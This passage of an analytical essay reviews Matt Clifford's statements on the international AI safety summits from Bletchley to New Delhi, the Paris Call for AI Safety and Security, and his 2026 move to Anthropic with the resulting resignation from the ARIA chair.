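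Ó hÉigeartaigh thought it would be a mistake to steer the next summit, in India, back towards Bletchley's goals. He argued that a single meeting on extreme risks, economic growth and social inclusion would set supporters of each against one another and produce something weak on all three. He wanted a separate process for safety and security, run with technical and security experts. It could begin with British and American cooperation on testing, then include other allies, with a country such as Singapore acting as a bridge to China. He expected this to suit Washington better, because a narrow focus on the most advanced models would not require broad regulation.

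### Safety returns outside the summit series

India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit. Safety was again a subject for particular sessions. At one, Eileen Donahoe warned that governance was fragmented and had few guardrails, according to the summary in Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination*. In March a Chatham House research paper, *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026), judged that international efforts were at risk of failure and that rapid progress might require a crisis. By September public alarm had risen sharply, partly because a researcher, Jacob Coxon, had resigned from Anthropic with a grave warning about AI. On 17 September King Charles met senior figures from the industry at Dumfries House in Scotland, including Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar. He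 asked them for "sufficient means of control before it is all too late", Chan (2026) reported in *The king and AI* for the Associated Press. The meeting produced no commitments, according to Stan (2026) in *We will not lose control of our destiny*.

Macron brought the subject back to Paris on 9 November, when he hosted a meeting, with many leaders joining by video, that agreed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. Its signatories cite the Seoul commitments and name loss of control as a risk, which the 2025 statement had not done. Developers promise to be able to shut down their models, even during training and internal use, and all signatories promise to share warnings of serious incidents. The first list had six countries. The version published a day later in the Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) has nine, now including Britain and Japan,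 and nine companies, among them Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Britain was therefore willing to sign a security text without the United States, although by then it had a new prime minister, Andy Burnham. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the Call was too weak. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that it sets no shared risk limits, so the thresholds promised in Seoul were still missing two and a half years later.

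Safety is on the agenda again, but mostly in forums outside the summit series. Burnham wants an agreement in 2027, when Britain chairs the G20 group of large economies. His proposed Manchester Compact would cover human intervention, incident reporting and independent safety checks, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). The G20 has an advantage over the Paris Call because both the United States and China are members. Krasodomski's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026), written for Chatham House, argues that Britain can use its presidency to lead on guardrails against loss of control but needs both countries' support. That will be difficult, since Trump rejected the idea of global AI rules when Burnham promoted them at the United Nations in September, as Stan's *'Rise to this moment'* (2026) reported.

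## What Clifford has said about the summits, 2024 to 2026

Clifford has rarely discussed the summits at length since he handed over to the French team. The main exception is a March 2024 interview, two months before Seoul, with Jordan Schneider, who hosts ChinaTalk, a podcast on China and technology. The transcript is titled *Matt Clifford*. By then Clifford had gone back to Entrepreneur First, where he was handing over the job of chief executive, and he still chaired ARIA.

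### A thin layer and a thick one

He told Schneider that the organisers had tried to create two separate layers at Bletchley. One was meant to be global, and they had said from the start that they expected it to be thin. The other, among Western countries, was "quite thick and getting thicker". He did not say what the Western layer contained, but presumably meant the testing agreement, which left China out.

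The British government decided early that talks on governing AI would not be credible without China, although some in Sunak's party disliked inviting it. Clifford went to Beijing before the summit and found that he was "pushing on an open door". At the Beijing Academy of AI, a research institute, his hosts listed the dangers in nearly the same terms as Western safety researchers, including models that copy themselves or help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. This surprised Clifford but not Schneider, who thought the Chinese discussion was "very much downstream" of the Western one. If Schneider was right, researchers in both places used similar terms because they had read the same work, which made the similarity weaker evidence that the two governments had separately reached the same view of the risks.

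Clifford put China's willingness to agree to the Bletchley Declaration down to timing. In late 2023 American export controls on advanced chips seemed to be working, and China felt very far behind, which gave it more reason to talk about restraint. By March 2024 Huawei's chips were still well short of Nvidia's H100, then the standard chip for training large models, but the gap was smaller than people had expected and Chinese confidence was returning. Clifford doubted that a summit held that May could have reached agreement even on the Bletchley Declaration, though he said he might be too pessimistic.

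Schneider asked what the legacy was if the window had been so brief. Clifford answered that a window leaves nothing lasting unless it produces something concrete, but written norms can last into a period when the balance of power is less certain. He called this small but important. He also expected more "track two" dialogue (unofficial talks between academics, companies and former officials), because China had been keen to send its academics and some of its companies to Bletchley.

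### How the argument has held up

China's conduct at Seoul fits Clifford's forecast. Its representatives attended, but its government signed none of the three texts.

Paris fits this explanation less well. Shortly before that summit, the Chinese company DeepSeek had achieved "frontier-level performance at a fraction of the cost", according to Stanford HAI's *AI Action Summit in Paris Highlights a Shifting Policy Landscape*. If confidence made China less cooperative, it should have been harder to win over in February 2025 than in 2023. But China signed the Paris statement, and the United States refused. The statement contained almost nothing about extreme risks, so China gave up very little by signing, and Clifford could still be right about texts that deal with limits on frontier AI.

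The larger gap in Clifford's account is the American position. In *The Paris AI Action Summit was a fork in the road*, written for Fortune, Kahn (2025) described Chinese researchers at the summit who complained of a new cold war between the US and China. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, found it difficult to be optimistic about cooperation on AI safety. Vance warned other countries that partnering with authoritarian regimes on technology meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master". The 2023 window therefore depended on American willingness to sit down with China as well as on China's sense of being behind, and Clifford had discussed only the second.

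The New Delhi summit adds little evidence either way. The consultancy DGA Group's briefing *AI Impact Summit Raises India’s Profile in Global AI Landscape* (2026) took the limited Chinese presence there as a sign of growing rivalry. But the summit fell in the week of the Lunar New Year, when many Chinese officials and executives would have been on holiday.

The scientific report is the best support for Clifford's claim that written agreements last. China still had a nominee on the panel for the 2026 edition, after the United States had dropped out. But the report also had a chair, a staff and a publication date, which the Declaration's promises lacked, and the hosts in Paris could commend Bletchley in a sentence while ignoring most of its subject. Written norms seem to last mainly when somebody has the job of carrying them out.

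Schneider's more basic objection was that Bletchley was an "easy case", because people readily agree that a new technology is a big deal, and that the hard part would come when Clifford's successors tried to set limits. Clifford thought this was fair. Ciaran Martin noted for the Blavatnik School of Government that the participants disagreed about what the problem was. This arguably made even Bletchley difficult, but it also supports Schneider's point, since countries could apparently sign the Declaration without settling their disagreement. They would have had to settle it to agree on risk thresholds, and the ministers who hoped to propose some after Seoul never did.

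Deeper cooperation among Western allies seemed more likely to work. During the New Delhi summit, Chatham House's *Do AI summits work?* (2026) likewise argued that smaller and regional gatherings were more likely to produce solutions than global ones. But in September 2026 the White House tried to see new models before the British testers did, which suggests that the trust between allies on which Clifford had relied also had limits.

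### Governments and the companies

In September 2024 TIME named Clifford one of the 100 most influential people in AI. By then he was vice-chair of the British institute's advisory board and chair of ARIA, and was working on an AI plan for the new Labour government.

TIME's *Matt Clifford* (2024) notes that governments developed nuclear weapons themselves, so officials knew how the technology was progressing, whereas private companies are building the most advanced AI. Governments have protocols for communicating with each other, Clifford said, but "until last year they didn't have that for OpenAI and Anthropic".

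This claim is modest and probably fair. It treats regular contact with the companies as an achievement in itself, and a government can hardly arrange to test a developer's models without contact. But contact does not give a government the right to see a model, as the institute's early trouble getting access showed.

### "Blowing it up" in Paris

By the time of the Paris summit, Clifford had become Starmer's adviser on AI opportunities. According to the Kennedy Memorial Trust's *Harnessing the power of AI*, the role included acting as an ambassador to leading AI companies and advising on Britain's "sovereign" AI capability, roughly its ability to develop and run AI without depending on other countries. The government had also published his AI Opportunities Action Plan in January 2025 and promised to implement all 50 recommendations, including a National Data Library and faster approval for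 data centres.

On Sunday 9 February, the day before the summit opened, Clifford spoke on a panel in Paris hosted by the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. He said it was "exciting" to see what the French team had done "in blowing it up". Kahn reported that Clifford meant this as a compliment. France had widened the summit to include bias, inequality, job losses and, above all, AI's economic opportunities. Kahn added that people worried about catastrophic risks might hear the phrase differently.

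The praise for a wider agenda has some basis in what Clifford said in 2023, when he counted bias as a safety risk and noted that countries without frontier companies were unsure of their place. But the French programme gave very little room to the three follow-up questions he had wanted later summits to address. His 2023 definition of safety explains why he might welcome additions to the agenda, though not why he would be excited about a programme that sidelined the original subject.

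His new work explains more of it. Four weeks earlier Clifford had published a plan for economic growth through AI, and according to Kahn he was mainly praising the economic opportunities. His public role had changed considerably. ITPro's *Who is Matt Clifford?* reports that in 2024 critics complained to the Financial Times that he had too much influence over British policy, partly because his focus was AI safety.

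Neither explanation is well supported, because the evidence is a few quoted words and a journalist's paraphrase. Clifford was a British government adviser speaking in the host city on the eve of the summit, so some of his enthusiasm may have been politeness. He also spoke before Vance's speech and before the countries issued their statement, so he could only have been praising the programme. He may have thought that a broad, festive global meeting did no harm as long as allies kept testing models elsewhere. That would fit what he had told Schneider about thin and thick layers, although there is no sign that he made the connection himself.

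No public record shows what part, if any, Clifford played in Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement two days later. LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025) reported Downing Street's explanation that the text did not reflect the government's position on those two subjects. Officials may well have asked for Clifford's opinion, since "opportunity" was his brief. But he no longer represented the prime minister in summit negotiations, and his job title doesn't show that he advised against signing.

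### Little comment since Paris

Clifford left Downing Street in the summer of 2025. His later public comments have mostly been about British growth, including a widely viewed speech that October on how to make the country rich again. He wrote his weekly newsletter on AI and geopolitics only from 2018 to 2022, before the summits. In early 2026 he made a podcast series about AI with Rory Stewart, a former Conservative minister. *The Future of Warfare* (Campbell, 2026) announced an episode on Europe's dependence on American AI and on who controls the technology in war.

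Clifford briefly discussed the Paris summit again in April 2026, this time to make an economic argument, in an interview with Amol Rajan for the BBC's *Going for Growth* (2026). He took Vance's speech to mean that the future of AI would be American models running on American chips. If so, he argued, AI could make the world richer while too little of the new wealth and tax revenue reached Britain. The government would then have less money to help people who lost their jobs, when they needed it most.

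Clifford argued that Britain should have some important AI companies of its own, without trying to be self-sufficient. He thought this would secure the country a place in international talks on AI and give ministers something to bargain with, even with allies. He said he had negotiated with officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations and had felt the lack of bargaining chips.

In 2023 Clifford had focused on access for testers, but in the BBC interview he was more concerned with whether Britain had the economic weight to make others listen. The White House's request to the companies five months later supports his worry, because it showed that Britain's early access depended on American consent. It is less clear that his remedy would have helped. A successful British developer would have given ministers something to offer in return, but the most capable models would still have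 been American.

Clifford does not appear to have commented publicly on the New Delhi summit, though its agenda was close to his own by then. Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit* (2026) describes a shift from safety towards spreading and using AI, and Clifford told the BBC that adoption was the most important thing for Britain to get right. At the summit, American officials promoted US chips, cloud services and models as a way for partners to become "sovereign". Clifford had used that word to mean having successful companies at home, so he had reason to be wary of the offer.

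### The move to Anthropic

On 2 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Clifford would be its managing director for international affairs, leading its work with governments outside North America and reporting to Tino Cuéllar, its chief global affairs officer. In a statement quoted by The Stack, a technology news site, Clifford wrote that no single actor should make the decisions that determine AI's effects. He added that people wanted "real agency" over the technology in their own societies, and that Anthropic took this seriously.

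He planned to remain chair of ARIA, which funds AI research with public money and is a customer of Anthropic. Officials had known about his new job since 31 July and had agreed safeguards in August, under which he would take no part in decisions that could benefit the company. *Anthropic insists job for UK innovation agency chair won't cause any conflict* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported the company's defence that ARIA's executives, not its chair, decided on purchases and on spending within programmes. Writing for the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee on 4 September, Onwurah called the arrangement a "clear conflict of interest" and the new job a "global lobbying role".

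Clifford decided to resign two days later, saying he did not want to distract from ARIA's work. The Guardian reported that pressure from senior MPs had forced him out. The science minister, McDonald (2026), told Onwurah that Clifford would stay until 6 November while the government looked for a successor, and that ARIA and Anthropic should not agree any partnerships in the meantime. The Next Web's *Matt Clifford quits as ARIA chair over his Anthropic job* points out that nobody has accused Clifford of acting improperly.

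The resignation dealt with ARIA but not with the critics' wider concern. Tom Brake of the campaign group Unlock Democracy argued that someone who takes detailed knowledge of AI policy into a company can weaken the state's position when it later wants to argue for caution. The openDemocracy opinion article *Matt Clifford joining Anthropic makes a joke of the UK’s sovereign AI* complained that British start-ups would now compete for contracts against a lobbyist who had the phone number of every politician who mattered. Brake's point applies directly to the summits, because Clifford helped negotiate the testing agreement for Britain and knows what its testers need and where they would compromise. Confidentiality rules can stop him from passing on documents, but he will still know how the government negotiates.

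Anything he has said since September 2026 about the summits or testing therefore warrants more caution. Anthropic signed the Seoul commitments and negotiates with governments over access to its models, and Clifford now has a professional interest in the outcome of those negotiations.

The appointment is a much weaker reason to discount what he said before it. Nothing public suggests that he was discussing a job with Anthropic in 2023 or 2024, and his argument then that companies should not assess their own work hardly served their interests. As a technology investor, he was never a disinterested observer. Readers can check his main claims without trusting him by comparing his forecast about China with what its government later signed.

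His statement on joining is harder to assess. It agrees with what he told the BBC in April, that he had gone into government partly because he did not want a few private American companies to determine how AI turned out. He now works for one of those companies, Anthropic, and the statement is vague about who else should decide. A company could consult governments, make the decisions itself and still be consistent with the statement. In 2023 Clifford wanted governments to test the most capable models before release, yet in the month he joined, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the British institute. Whether he argues for such tests inside the company will be better evidence of his present views than the statement is.
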